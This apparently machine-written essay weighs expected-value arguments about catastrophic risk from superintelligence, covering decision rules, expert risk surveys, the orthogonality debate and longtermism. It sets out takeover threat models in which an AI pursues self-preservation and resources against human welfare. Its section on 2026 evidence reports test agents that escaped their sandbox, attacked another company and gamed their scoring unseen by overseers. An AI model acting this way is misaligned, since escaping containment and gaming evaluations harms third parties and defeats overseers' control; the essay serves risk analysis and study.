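# Weighing catastrophic risk from superintelligence by its outcomes: the case for caution and the objections

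## What is the argument from outcomes to caution?

A superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Leading AI companies are trying to build one, and some people who study the prospect think it could kill everyone or permanently strip humanity of control over its future. The argument from outcomes to caution holds that people should judge a choice by its outcomes for everyone it affects, and that the loss of humanity would be so large and final that even a low chance of it can outweigh the benefits of going ahead. If so, developers and governments should hold back, at least until the chance is much lower.

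### Judging choices by their outcomes

The argument rests on consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends only on how good its outcomes are. A consequentialist who thinks it is wrong to break a promise thinks so because of the harm that follows, and gives the promise itself no separate weight. Utilitarianism, the theory of Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, is the best-known version. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* breaks utilitarianism down into eleven claims, most of which a philosopher can accept or reject separately. The argument for caution relies most on the claims that outcomes for all people count, whatever society they belong to, and that a benefit to one person matters as much as a similar benefit to anyone else. It doesn't need a particular account of what makes an outcome good, because pleasure, satisfied desires,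 knowledge and friendship would all end with humanity.

Consequentialists disagree about whether to judge an act by its actual outcome or by the outcomes that were likely or foreseeable when the agent chose. Suppose Alice buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home, and the bus crashes and kills him. If the actual outcome is what matters, Alice acted wrongly, though she isn't to blame. Many people find that absurd, so some consequentialists judge by likely or foreseeable outcomes instead. Advice about whether to launch a superintelligence has to use this second standard, because it must be given before anyone knows the actual outcome.

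The usual tool for such advice is expected value: the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For an act A with possible outcomes o, each with probability P(o) and value V(o),

EV(A) = Σ P(o) × V(o).

*Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60 percent. Carrying it is worth 5 in any weather. Leaving it at home is worth 10 if the day stays dry and 0 if it rains, so its expected value is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4, and the walker should take the umbrella. If carrying it is instead worth 4, a dry walk without it 8, and getting wet 2, then leaving it at home has an expected value of 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4, and the walker should leave it. The decision changes even though the walker ranks the outcomes in the same order, because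 the differences in value between them have changed. For the same reason, to calculate the expected value of building superintelligence, we need some idea of how much worse extinction would be than the alternatives, beyond knowing that it would be the worst outcome.

### How a superintelligence could cause a catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The term goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorted risks by how many people they threaten and whether the victims could recover. Bostrom reserved the word "existential" for risks that are both global and terminal. A genocide is terminal for its victims but local. A Nazi-style regime that ruled for a decade would be horrible, but humanity could recover from it. Extinction is the clearest case of an existential catastrophe, but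 a world in which people live on with no prospect of regaining control of their future would also qualify.

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) sets out the short case for expecting such an outcome from superintelligence, which rests on three claims. The first is that people can build a machine vastly superior to humans in the abilities that matter for taking over the world. Humans are products of imperfect evolution and probably nowhere near the ceiling of possible intelligence, and thinking is at bottom information processing, which silicon can do as well as brain tissue. The second is that people may build such a machine soon. Häggström considers this much more debatable than the first claim, but by August 2025 many experts' forecasts had shrunk from decades to single-digit years, and the length of the tasks that AI systems could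 complete was growing exponentially. The third is that unless developers make sure the machine's goals match human values, it may develop other goals and put them ahead of human welfare. Almost any final goal is compatible with high intelligence and gives a capable system a reason to preserve itself and acquire resources. Researchers have already found current systems misbehaving despite their developers' efforts to prevent it. If these claims are right, people who keep building more capable systems without solving the problem of goals risk a conflict that they could lose.

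Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, lay out a similar argument premise by premise and test one route to superintelligence, in which a system repeatedly redesigns itself to be more intelligent. A system able to do this might not be inclined to. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has speculated that a "wall" of growing complexity limits every kind of intelligence, and each improvement might also take more work than the last. Defenders answer that more intelligence helps with nearly any goal, so most systems would have a reason to seek it. They also need to show only that such self-improvement could happen, because the argument as Vold and Harris reconstruct it concludes only that it is *possible* to build AI systems that threaten humanity's existence. That conclusion makes the probability of catastrophe greater than zero, but a calculation of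 expected value also needs an estimate of how much greater.

### The decision rule

Take a choice between launching a superintelligence and holding back. Let p be the catastrophe probability, the chance that the launch causes an existential catastrophe. Let B be the gain if things go well and L the loss if they go badly, both measured against holding back, so that holding back itself has the value zero. The expected value of going ahead is then

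(1 − p) × B − p × L.

This is greater than zero only if

p < B / (B + L).

The right-hand side is the highest risk worth taking. If the loss would equal the gain, the limit is 50 percent. If the loss would be 99 times the gain, the limit is B / (B + 99B), or 1 percent. In that case, going ahead at a risk of 0.5 percent has an expected value of 0.995B − 0.495B, a net gain of 0.5B. At a risk of 2 percent, the expected value is 0.98B − 1.98B, a net loss of B. The model allows for only two outcomes, though B and L can stand for averages over many better and worse ones.

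Häggström opens with the example of a taxi driver who proposes to jump a drawbridge that has begun to lift. The jump would save five minutes and carry a 1 percent chance of killing all four people in the car. A 1 percent risk is worth taking only if the possible loss is less than 99 times the gain, and 99 times five minutes is a little over eight hours. Passengers who value a minute saved as much as a minute of life should therefore agree only if each of them has less than about eight hours to live.

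The computer scientist Scott Aaronson coined the name "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept in order to continue AI development, and gave his own as 2 percent. Under the rule, this means he treats the loss as 49 times the gain. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new AI model separately. If every release carried a 2 percent risk, humanity's chance of surviving would fall below one half by the thirty-fifth release. Aaronson accepted some risk because he hoped AI would save humanity from other dangers, and humanity can collect that benefit only once. A limit based on that benefit therefore has to cover the total risk of AI development.

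Because each person counts equally, the number of people at risk goes straight into L. Häggström takes a new AI model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. With 8 billion people alive, that is

8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000 expected deaths,

which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for one technical product. He does not treat the figure as decisive. Multiplying a very small probability by a very large loss is a disputed practice, and he declines to call the risk forbidden on the strength of this sum alone. His own estimate of the present danger is nowhere near one in a million, however. He puts it in double digits of percent, and at 10 percent the same multiplication gives 800 million expected deaths. These figures cover only people alive today; counting the generations who would otherwise have followed makes them far larger.

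### Why it matters that the loss is final

After an ordinary disaster, survivors can repair the damage and change their ways. Bostrom observed in 2002 that people learned to manage risk by trial and error, from experience with poisonous foods, car accidents, epidemics, the Chernobyl reactor fire and two world wars. Extinction would leave nobody to learn from the mistake. After a permanent loss of control, survivors might understand the mistake but would be unable to correct it.

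Finality affects both sides of the inequality. The loss from most mistakes is limited because people can recover, and the harm from a ruined economy or a flooded city lessens after some years. Nobody recovers from an existential catastrophe, so L includes everything of value that would otherwise have followed. Finality also makes p hard to estimate. Engineers learn how often aircraft fail by studying past failures, but no such record can exist for the end of humanity. Bostrom therefore concludes that people have to foresee this kind of danger and pay for prevention in advance.

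The physicists of the Manhattan Project faced a version of this problem before the first nuclear test in July 1945, when some of them wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three physicists found ignition very unlikely, but they ended their report, which Häggström quotes, by calling further work "highly desirable". The test went ahead. Scientists now know that ignition was physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as the first man-made existential risk because the people who made the decision did not know that. He treats probability here as a degree of belief, the best estimate someone can form on present evidence, and holds that decisions have to rest on it even if the danger later turns out never to have been real. The p in the decision rule is the same kind of estimate, so a successful launch would not prove that the risk had been worth taking, just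 as the bus crash does not make Alice's choice foolish.

### When the same rule favours haste

The inequality does not by itself support caution. If B is large enough relative to L, the limit on p approaches 100 percent, and going ahead is the better choice even when catastrophe is very likely. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues along these lines, comparing a launch to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. In his simplest model, people have on average 40 years left to live without superintelligence. If a launch succeeds, new medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching then lengthens the average life if (1 − p) × 1,400 is more than 40, which means p must be below about 97 percent. This is the same decision rule, with B equal to 1,360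 years and L equal to 40.

The result depends on counting only people alive now and on comparing an immediate launch with never launching. It also depends on the enormous gain assumed from success. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would drop to 20 / (20 + 40), or one third. The 97 percent figure is the point at which a launch stops raising life expectancy, and whether a launch at such odds would be right is a separate question.

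Even so, the model shows that counting only the deaths AI might cause leaves out the deaths it might prevent. Bostrom puts deaths from disease, ageing and other misfortunes at 170,000 a day, or 8,000 every 68 minutes. If a successful superintelligence would prevent nearly all of those deaths, then delaying it by little more than an hour would lead to as many expected deaths as a one-in-a-million risk of extinction.

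Other assumptions give answers in between. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few percent from AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's) can easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept more risk. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. His disagreement with Bostrom cannot be only about the probability. Two people could agree that the risk is 20 percent, for example, and still draw opposite conclusions, because 20 percent is ten times Aaronson's limit but far below 97 percent. Anyone who recommends caution on the basis of outcomes has to show that, at the level of risk humanity actually faces, the loss is large enough relative to the gain.

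### Premises open to dispute

The most obvious objection is to the probability. An existential catastrophe has no precedent, so, as Vold and Harris acknowledge, any estimate of when or how one might happen is subjective, and nobody can verify it by observation. Häggström accepts that others may dispute his double-digit figure, but he argues that developers bear the burden of showing, before deployment, that the risk is small.

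People who agree on the probability of catastrophe may still disagree about the size of the loss, because it depends on whose lives count and on what would happen if nobody built superintelligence. Aaronson accepted a 2 percent risk largely because he thought so much else threatens humanity. A worse outlook without superintelligence reduces the possible loss from launching it and increases the possible gain.

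The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes four major challenges to expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice on which the decision rule draws: unbounded value, incommensurable goods, imprecise probabilities and risk aversion. If the loss has no upper bound, the limit falls towards zero and any risk is too much. If longer lives and the survival of the species have no common measure, B and L cannot be added together. Someone whose evidence supports only a range, perhaps 1 to 30 percent, may have no single p to compare with the limit. And a risk-averse person gives the worst outcome more weight than a plain average would. Many consequentialists also have a practical doubt. They judge whether an act is right by the value of its outcomes, but they often advise against calculating that value case by case, because people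 who do so are too likely to miscalculate. A developer who stands to profit from a launch could easily make that mistake.

Finally, outcomes may not be all that matters. In one thought experiment, a surgeon can save five patients by secretly killing a healthy visitor and giving them the organs. Five lives outweigh one, yet most people find the act abominable. Some consequentialists accept the killing in a case this unrealistic. Others revise their theory, for instance by treating a killing as worse than a death that nobody causes. Applied to superintelligence, that revision would add weight to L and lower the limit, because a launch that went wrong would kill people whom the developers had put in danger, while most deaths during a delay would come from age and disease. Other critics reject the calculation itself and hold that a few people may not impose such a risk on everyone else without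 consent, however good the expected outcome.

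## How likely is a catastrophe, and how far can the estimates be trusted?

Published estimates of the chance that AI will kill or permanently disempower humanity range from less than 1 percent to near certainty. Whether a person who adopts Scott Aaronson's limit of 2 percent would continue AI development therefore depends on which estimate they accept.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Since 2016 Katja Grace's research project AI Impacts has run four surveys of people who publish at top AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* describes the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. One question was how likely progress in AI was to lead to human extinction or to an equally lasting and "severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk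 Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean was higher because some respondents gave very large numbers. About 68 percent of respondents thought that AI able to outperform humans at every task was more likely to turn out well than badly, though almost half of this group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance.

Grace's team ran the fourth survey in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The team invited 19,874 people, and about one in ten replied, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The median answer to the same question had doubled to 10 percent, and the mean was 18.3 percent. Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance, and 26 percent gave at least a 25 percent chance.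 Someone who had no view of their own and trusted every respondent equally would adopt the mean, because the few very high answers might be right.

These researchers know how AI systems work, but they have no special training in forecasting, and their answers to other questions are inconsistent. In the fourth survey, they gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. They gave the same odds for the automation of every occupation by 2098, although a machine that can do every task can do every job. If wording can shift a date by 56 years, it might also shift a probability of extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the framing of the extinction question in the 2023 survey. Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that four versions of the risk question produced similar answers. The sample also probably underrepresents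 researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its names.

Smaller and more selective groups give much higher figures. Before a public event at Harvard on existential risk from AI, attendees answered a slightly different version of the question, and their median answer was between 40 and 60 percent. In interviews with current and former staff of the leading laboratories, Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50 percent, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 percent or more. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that the interviewers call their sample unrepresentative, because they approached people through their own contacts and those with something to say were more likely to agree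 to an interview.

Agreement between studies can also mislead. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) reports that 241 language models from 33 developers, when asked the AI Impacts question, gave the same median as the fourth survey. The models had probably absorbed the figure from their training data, so their answers add no independent support. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10 percent likely to have "catastrophic" outcomes within five years. These figures can't be compared directly with the surveys', because a financial loss of 100 billion dollars was enough to count as a catastrophe, and humanity would easily recover from that.

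### Experts and superforecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on existential risks for 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting events. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. For an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12 percent and about 2 percent.

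Each group has a possible bias. People who fear AI are more likely to make a career of studying its dangers, which could push the experts' figure up. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within months or a few years, where expecting little to change serves them well, but that habit may mislead them on AI. In the tournament, superforecasters gave about a 2 percent chance, and experts about 9 percent, that an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems did so in July of that year. That miss counts against any low estimate of extinction that depends on slow progress, but it is little evidence about whether capable systems would turn against people.

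In the spring of 2026 the institute asked again about an AI catastrophe that would kill at least a tenth of humanity. A Greek version of a Bloomberg article, published on Insider.gr, describes these polls as the best available attempt at forecasting AI. The article concludes that AI probably won't kill everyone, but that the odds remain worryingly high.

### The case for near certainty

The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods and understanding would kill everyone. Developers adjust billions of numbers until an AI system behaves well in training, rather than writing its goals into it, and nobody can tell from those numbers what it will pursue afterwards. Evolution gave humans a taste for sweetness because sugar supplied energy, but humans now make sweeteners with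 no energy in them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to drift similarly from its makers' intentions. They argue that almost any goal it ended up with would be easier to achieve with the matter and energy that people need to live, and that it would win the resulting conflict, leaving developers no second attempt.

An argument like this becomes less likely to hold with each uncertain step. If four steps are each 90 percent likely, the conclusion is only about 66 percent likely. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that the steps are not independent, because very few possible goals leave room for humans, and a developer who cannot precisely control an AI's goals will almost surely give it goals that do not. But training starts from human writing and rewards behaviour that people approve of, so it might produce goals much closer to human ones than a random draw would. Being nearly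 certain of catastrophe requires confidence that even these goals would leave no room for humans.

### What such a probability means

There are no past launches from which to calculate a frequency, so a 10 percent estimate is a degree of belief. The person who holds it thinks a catastrophe is about as likely as drawing the one black ball from a bag of ten. Such estimates should still be consistent with each other and change with new evidence. For example, someone who estimates a 10 percent chance of extinction by AI cannot consistently estimate a 5 percent chance of extinction from all causes. Refusing to name a number does not avoid the question, because under the decision rule a launch makes sense only if the risk is below the limit.

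The outcome will not show whose estimate was best, because people who say 1 percent and people who say 20 percent both expect humanity to survive. A good record on other questions is some reason to trust a forecaster, but a weaker one when the new question is so unlike the old ones. Small differences, such as between 8 and 12 percent, mean very little.

The estimates also concern different events. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, limited his estimate to ten years. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) mentions a far higher estimate from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly attached a condition about regulation.

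| Who | Estimate | Event | Period or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, fourth survey | 10% (median) | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | No end date |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | 3% (median) | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | 0.38% (median) | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 |
| Hubinger | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Within ten years |
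| Williams | 70% | Human extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Near certainty | Everyone dies | If anyone builds superintelligence with current methods |

The decision rule uses the probability of catastrophe *given* a launch, but most of these figures also account for the chance that nobody launches a superintelligence. Suppose someone estimates a 10 percent chance of an AI catastrophe this century and a 50 percent chance of a launch. If only a superintelligence could cause the catastrophe, the probability given a launch is 10 / 50, or 20 percent. Survey figures can therefore understate the probability that a developer should use when deciding whether to launch.

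### Does the argument use "intelligence" in two senses?

Many of the higher estimates depend on an argument that some philosophers consider invalid. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct its premises as the claim that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal. Together these seem to imply that superintelligence poses an existential risk.

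Müller and Cannon accept each premise on its most charitable reading, but they find that the premises then use "intelligence" in different senses. A system that escapes human control needs general intelligence, the full range of human abilities at a higher level. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end. The premises together therefore don't prove the conclusion.

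Müller and Cannon think the argument also fails if it uses a single meaning of intelligence throughout. A generally intelligent system could think about its goals and revise them, as people do, so a superintelligence trained to count grains of sand might well conclude that this was a waste of time. A purely instrumental system seems harmless. AlphaGo plays Go better than any human, but it has no information about anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, an improved version would have to realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that killing all humans would help it win. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that could think so far beyond the game would never conclude that some things matter more than winning at Go.

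They consider two ways out. One is that no goal may be better than any other, leaving the system nothing to find out. But those who warn of existential risk neither state nor defend this assumption. The other is that the system might see what is right but lack the motivation to do it. This second claim would need its own defence, and it would make the orthogonality thesis unnecessary.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answers that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals. But it needs a standard for judging whether another goal would be better, and that standard is its present goal. A system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible will judge a switch to nature conservation by whether it would lead to more paperclips. Normally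 it would not, so the system keeps its goal. It might switch if a stronger AI threatened to destroy every paperclip unless it did, but it would still be judging the switch by its effect on paperclips.

Häggström responds to the idea that the Go system supposedly cannot reach certain thoughts by separating being able to consider a claim from being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but it is too intelligent to believe so. Its response to the claim that sparing humanity is better, other things being equal, depends on what "better" means. If it means "more wins at Go", the claim is false and the system will reject it. If it means "more pleasure and less suffering", the system can accept the claim and still not care.

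This result would change only if objective moral truths existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and discovering them made the agent act on them. Häggström calls this demanding combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He admits that his defence is partly circular, because it assumes that a system can have a stable final goal, which is part of the theory he is defending. Even if all three assumptions held, they might not save humanity, since the true morality might require replacing humans with something that feels more pleasure.

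Häggström's reply repairs the inference but leaves a premise that reasonable people can doubt. Doubting it lowers the estimated risk only in proportion to the doubt. Suppose the risk is 10 percent if the Tall Order is false and zero if it is true. Someone who thinks the Tall Order is 30 percent likely to be true should then put the risk at 7 percent. To get down to 0.1 percent on this ground alone, they would have to be 99 percent sure of it. Müller and Cannon end with a similar caution, saying that they might be wrong and that the possible loss is large enough to justify further study.

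### When the safety argument itself may be wrong

The same reasoning applies to any calculation that yields a very small risk. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is the risk *if* the calculation is sound. The theory behind it could be false, the model could leave out something important, or somebody could have made an arithmetical mistake. The total risk is therefore

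P(catastrophe) = P(sound) × P(catastrophe if sound) + P(flawed) × P(catastrophe if flawed).

Take a report that puts a risk at one in a billion. Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that the risk would be 1 percent if it is. Then

0.999 × 0.000000001 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00001,

or 1 in 100,000. That is 10,000 times the stated figure, and almost all of it comes from the possible flaw. Making the stated figure even smaller would change nothing. To bring the second term down to one in a billion, the authors would have to be so reliable that only one such argument in ten million was flawed.

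The physicists who asked whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere had this problem. They compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would release with the energy that the hot gas would lose as radiation, and found that the losses would always be greater, so any fire would die out. The argument was complex and had little experimental support. Its conclusion was right, but weapons physicists later made a serious mistake about the Castle Bravo test of 1954. They expected an explosion of about 6 megatons, but it reached 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. The fallout reached inhabited islands.

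The formula also has a weakness, because it requires an estimate of the risk if the argument is flawed, and that estimate cannot come from the argument itself. Kettles would be just as harmless if a proof that they will not destroy the world contained an error. The 1 percent in the example is a judgment about how dangerous the activity looks without the proof, and many researchers put the figure for superintelligence well above 1 percent.

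Doubts about an argument also reduce very high estimates. Suppose someone thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are 80 percent likely to be right, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 99 percent if they are right and 5 percent if they are wrong. The overall risk is then 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.05, or about 80 percent.

### The evidence of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The OpenAI researchers running the test did not know this was happening. OpenAI invited the research groups METR and Redwood Research to investigate. According to SMARTmania, they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored and how to game it. Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents.

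The agents looked far beyond their assigned task for ways to score well, much as the imagined Go player looks beyond the board, and about 700 of them attacked another company without questioning the aim enough to stop. This supports Häggström's claim that wide-ranging reasoning can still serve a narrow goal, though Müller and Cannon could answer that a far more intelligent system would reflect more. The attack does not show that AI systems want power for its own sake, or that they could defeat a determined human response.

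Developers nevertheless rate the danger from their present systems as low. In 2025 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4 carried a very low, though not negligible, risk of acting on its own in ways that lead to catastrophe. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reports that Hubinger said in September 2026 that the risk from available models remained low, the same week he gave his figure of more than 10 percent for the coming decade. The two statements are compatible because the higher figure concerns systems that nobody has built yet, so a low rating today is poor evidence about superintelligence.

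Even as a rating of present systems, it depends on a safety argument, which usually includes the claim that staff would notice dangerous behaviour in time. The Hugging Face attack is a reason to trust that claim less. If a developer raised its estimate of the chance of a flaw in its safety argument from 1 percent to 10 percent, its estimated risk under the formula above would rise almost tenfold, even if its models had not changed.

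The incidents should raise the probability of an existential catastrophe only to the extent that they were more likely in a world heading for one than in a safe world. Careless testing could produce such attacks in a safe world too, and public alarm may make the future safer. After the attack, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI spoke in favour of slowing down. If the incidents were twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe, which is a generous assumption, the odds double. An expert who began at 3 percent should then move to about 6 percent, and a superforecaster who began at 0.38 percent to about 0.76 percent, which leaves them on opposite sides of Aaronson's limit.

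## How much do people who do not yet exist add to the stakes?

Aaronson's limit of 2 percent implies that losing humanity would be 49 times as bad as the gain from AI would be good. Someone who agreed with him about every fact could put the loss at millions of times the gain by also counting the people who would have lived later. Earth may stay habitable for another billion years, so future people could outnumber the 8 billion alive now by more than a million to one. Philosophers disagree about whether it would be a loss if those people never existed.

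### Parfit's three outcomes

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the people alive, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think that the bigger difference was between peace and the 99 percent war, but he thought that the difference between the 99 percent war and extinction was "very much greater". A later study asked people a version of the question and found that most answered as he expected, according to an article from the Prindle Institute (2022).

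If only deaths count, the majority is right that the first 99 percent matters more than the last 1 percent. With 8 billion people alive, a war that kills 99 percent of them kills 7.92 billion, and killing the rest adds only 80 million deaths. But 80 million survivors could rebuild, whereas extinction would rule out nearly all of civilisation's possible history. Civilisation began a few thousand years ago, and if its possible history were a single day, less than a second would have passed.

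Parfit expected two groups to agree with him. Utilitarians would count the happiness that future people would have had. Others, who care little about the sum of happiness and more about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world, would say that the highest achievements still lie ahead. This second view gives people who don't add up wellbeing a reason to fear extinction, but it doesn't imply that the loss grows in proportion to the number of future people, which the largest estimates of the stakes depend on.

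### Speed against safety

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with an apparent argument for settling space quickly. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes the Milky Way, contains roughly 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10¹⁰ people, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at once. If each person lived about a century, every second of delay in settling it would lose more than 10¹³ possible lives. Minds running on computers would raise the total to about 10³⁸ lives per century. If those lives would be good, settling the supercluster one second sooner seems to do more good than almost any charity.

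However, humanity gets none of this if it dies out first. Let T be the number of years for which the resources remain usable, v the value of using them for a year, and s the chance that humanity survives to do so. The expected value of the future is then

s × v × T.

Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds 0.01 × v × T. A delay of d years costs s × v × d, which is at most v × d. The extra safety is therefore worth the delay whenever

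d < 0.01 × T.

If the future could last a billion years (T), reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years. Bostrom's figure is "over 10 million years", consistent with his point that galaxies last for billions of years. The value of each year, v, appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out, so the answer depends on how long the future could last and hardly at all on how many people would live in it.

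The same arithmetic applies to superintelligence. Suppose holding back means launching ten years later with no risk. Launching now would gain ten years of a good future but risk losing nearly a billion. The limit in the decision rule is then 10 / 1,000,000,000, or one in 100 million, far below all the published estimates of the danger.

The result holds only if the delay makes the launch safer; otherwise, the delay is a pure loss. A permanent ban could be even worse. Suppose humanity would have 10¹⁴ more lives on Earth without superintelligence, and 10³⁶ across the Milky Way with it. The possible gain would then so far exceed the possible loss that the decision rule would permit a launch with a risk of almost 100 percent. Someone who reasons this way should want to wait until a launch is safe, but has little reason to rule one out permanently unless humanity could settle the galaxy without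 superintelligence.

In 2013 Bostrom restated the case without space travel or digital minds. If a billion people live on Earth at any time for a billion years, and each lives for a century, the total is

1,000,000,000 × 1,000,000,000 / 100 = 10¹⁶ lives.

One millionth of one percentage point is 10⁻⁸, so lowering extinction risk by that amount saves 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸, or 100 million, expected lives. Bostrom drew a rule of thumb from this for people who want to do good impartially. He called it "maxipok": maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against the rule, which ignores differences between OK outcomes.

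### The case for strong longtermism

*Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) describes longtermism as, roughly, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) defends a more demanding version, which holds that in the most important decisions people face today, the best options are those that are best for the far future, and that most of the good these options do comes more than about a century from now.

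Their benchmark is nets that protect people from malarial mosquitoes, which save a life for around $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. Spending on the far future can beat this only if its effects last. Most effects of an action probably fade or become impossible to predict, but some states of the world persist once reached. Extinction is the clearest example, since humans would almost certainly not evolve again. An action that makes such a state less likely affects everyone who would have lived afterwards.

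Greaves and MacAskill then multiply the reduction in risk that $100 buys by the expected number of future people. Their main estimate of that number is 10²⁴. Their most cautious estimate, 10¹⁴, assumes that humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species.

| Use of $100 | Lives saved if 10²⁴ people are to come | If 10¹⁸ | If 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosquito nets (near-term benefits only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
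| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making superintelligence safer | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

The estimate for superintelligence is based on two assumptions: that the chance of a catastrophe within a century is 0.1 percent, and that a billion dollars of well-chosen spending would prevent 1 percent of such catastrophes. That spending would lower the risk by 0.001 percentage points, so each $100 would lower it by one part in a trillion. If 10¹⁴ people are yet to live, each $100 would save 100 lives in expectation.

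Work on superintelligence is the only option that does more good than the nets on every estimate, but it also has the weakest evidence. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that there are no hard data on how much such work achieves. The 0.1 percent risk is low compared with the surveys of AI researchers, so the doubtful number is the share of that risk that money can remove. They calculate that the nets would do more good if there were 10¹⁴ people to come, the risk were 0.001 percent, and a billion dollars removed only 0.001 percent of it. They think it would be unreasonable to believe all three. Asteroid detection has much firmer numbers, but it does less good than the nets on the most cautious estimate.

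The argument also depends on future wellbeing counting as much as present wellbeing. If people discount it by 1 percent a year merely because it comes later, all future years together are worth about as much as 100 years now, and Bostrom's percentage point of safety is worth a delay of about one year instead of 10 million. Nearly all moral philosophers reject this kind of discounting, because a person in pain in the year 3000 would suffer no less than a person in pain today. At 1 percent a year, that future pain would count for about 1/20,000 as much. Economists are more divided. In one survey of experts on discounting, 38 percent agreed with a rate of zero.

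### Is it a loss if people never exist?

Bostrom's figures, and those of Greaves and MacAskill, rely on the total view, which holds that an outcome is better the more total wellbeing it contains, whether that wellbeing comes from making existing people happier or from creating happy people. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be better or worse only for particular people, so extinction is terrible for those it kills but deprives later generations of nothing, because they never exist.

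Many people find the person-affecting view natural. A couple wrongs nobody by deciding not to have children, and few people grieve for the billions who might have been living on Mars. The philosopher Jan Narveson described himself and others who think this way as "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Philosophers call this the intuition of neutrality.

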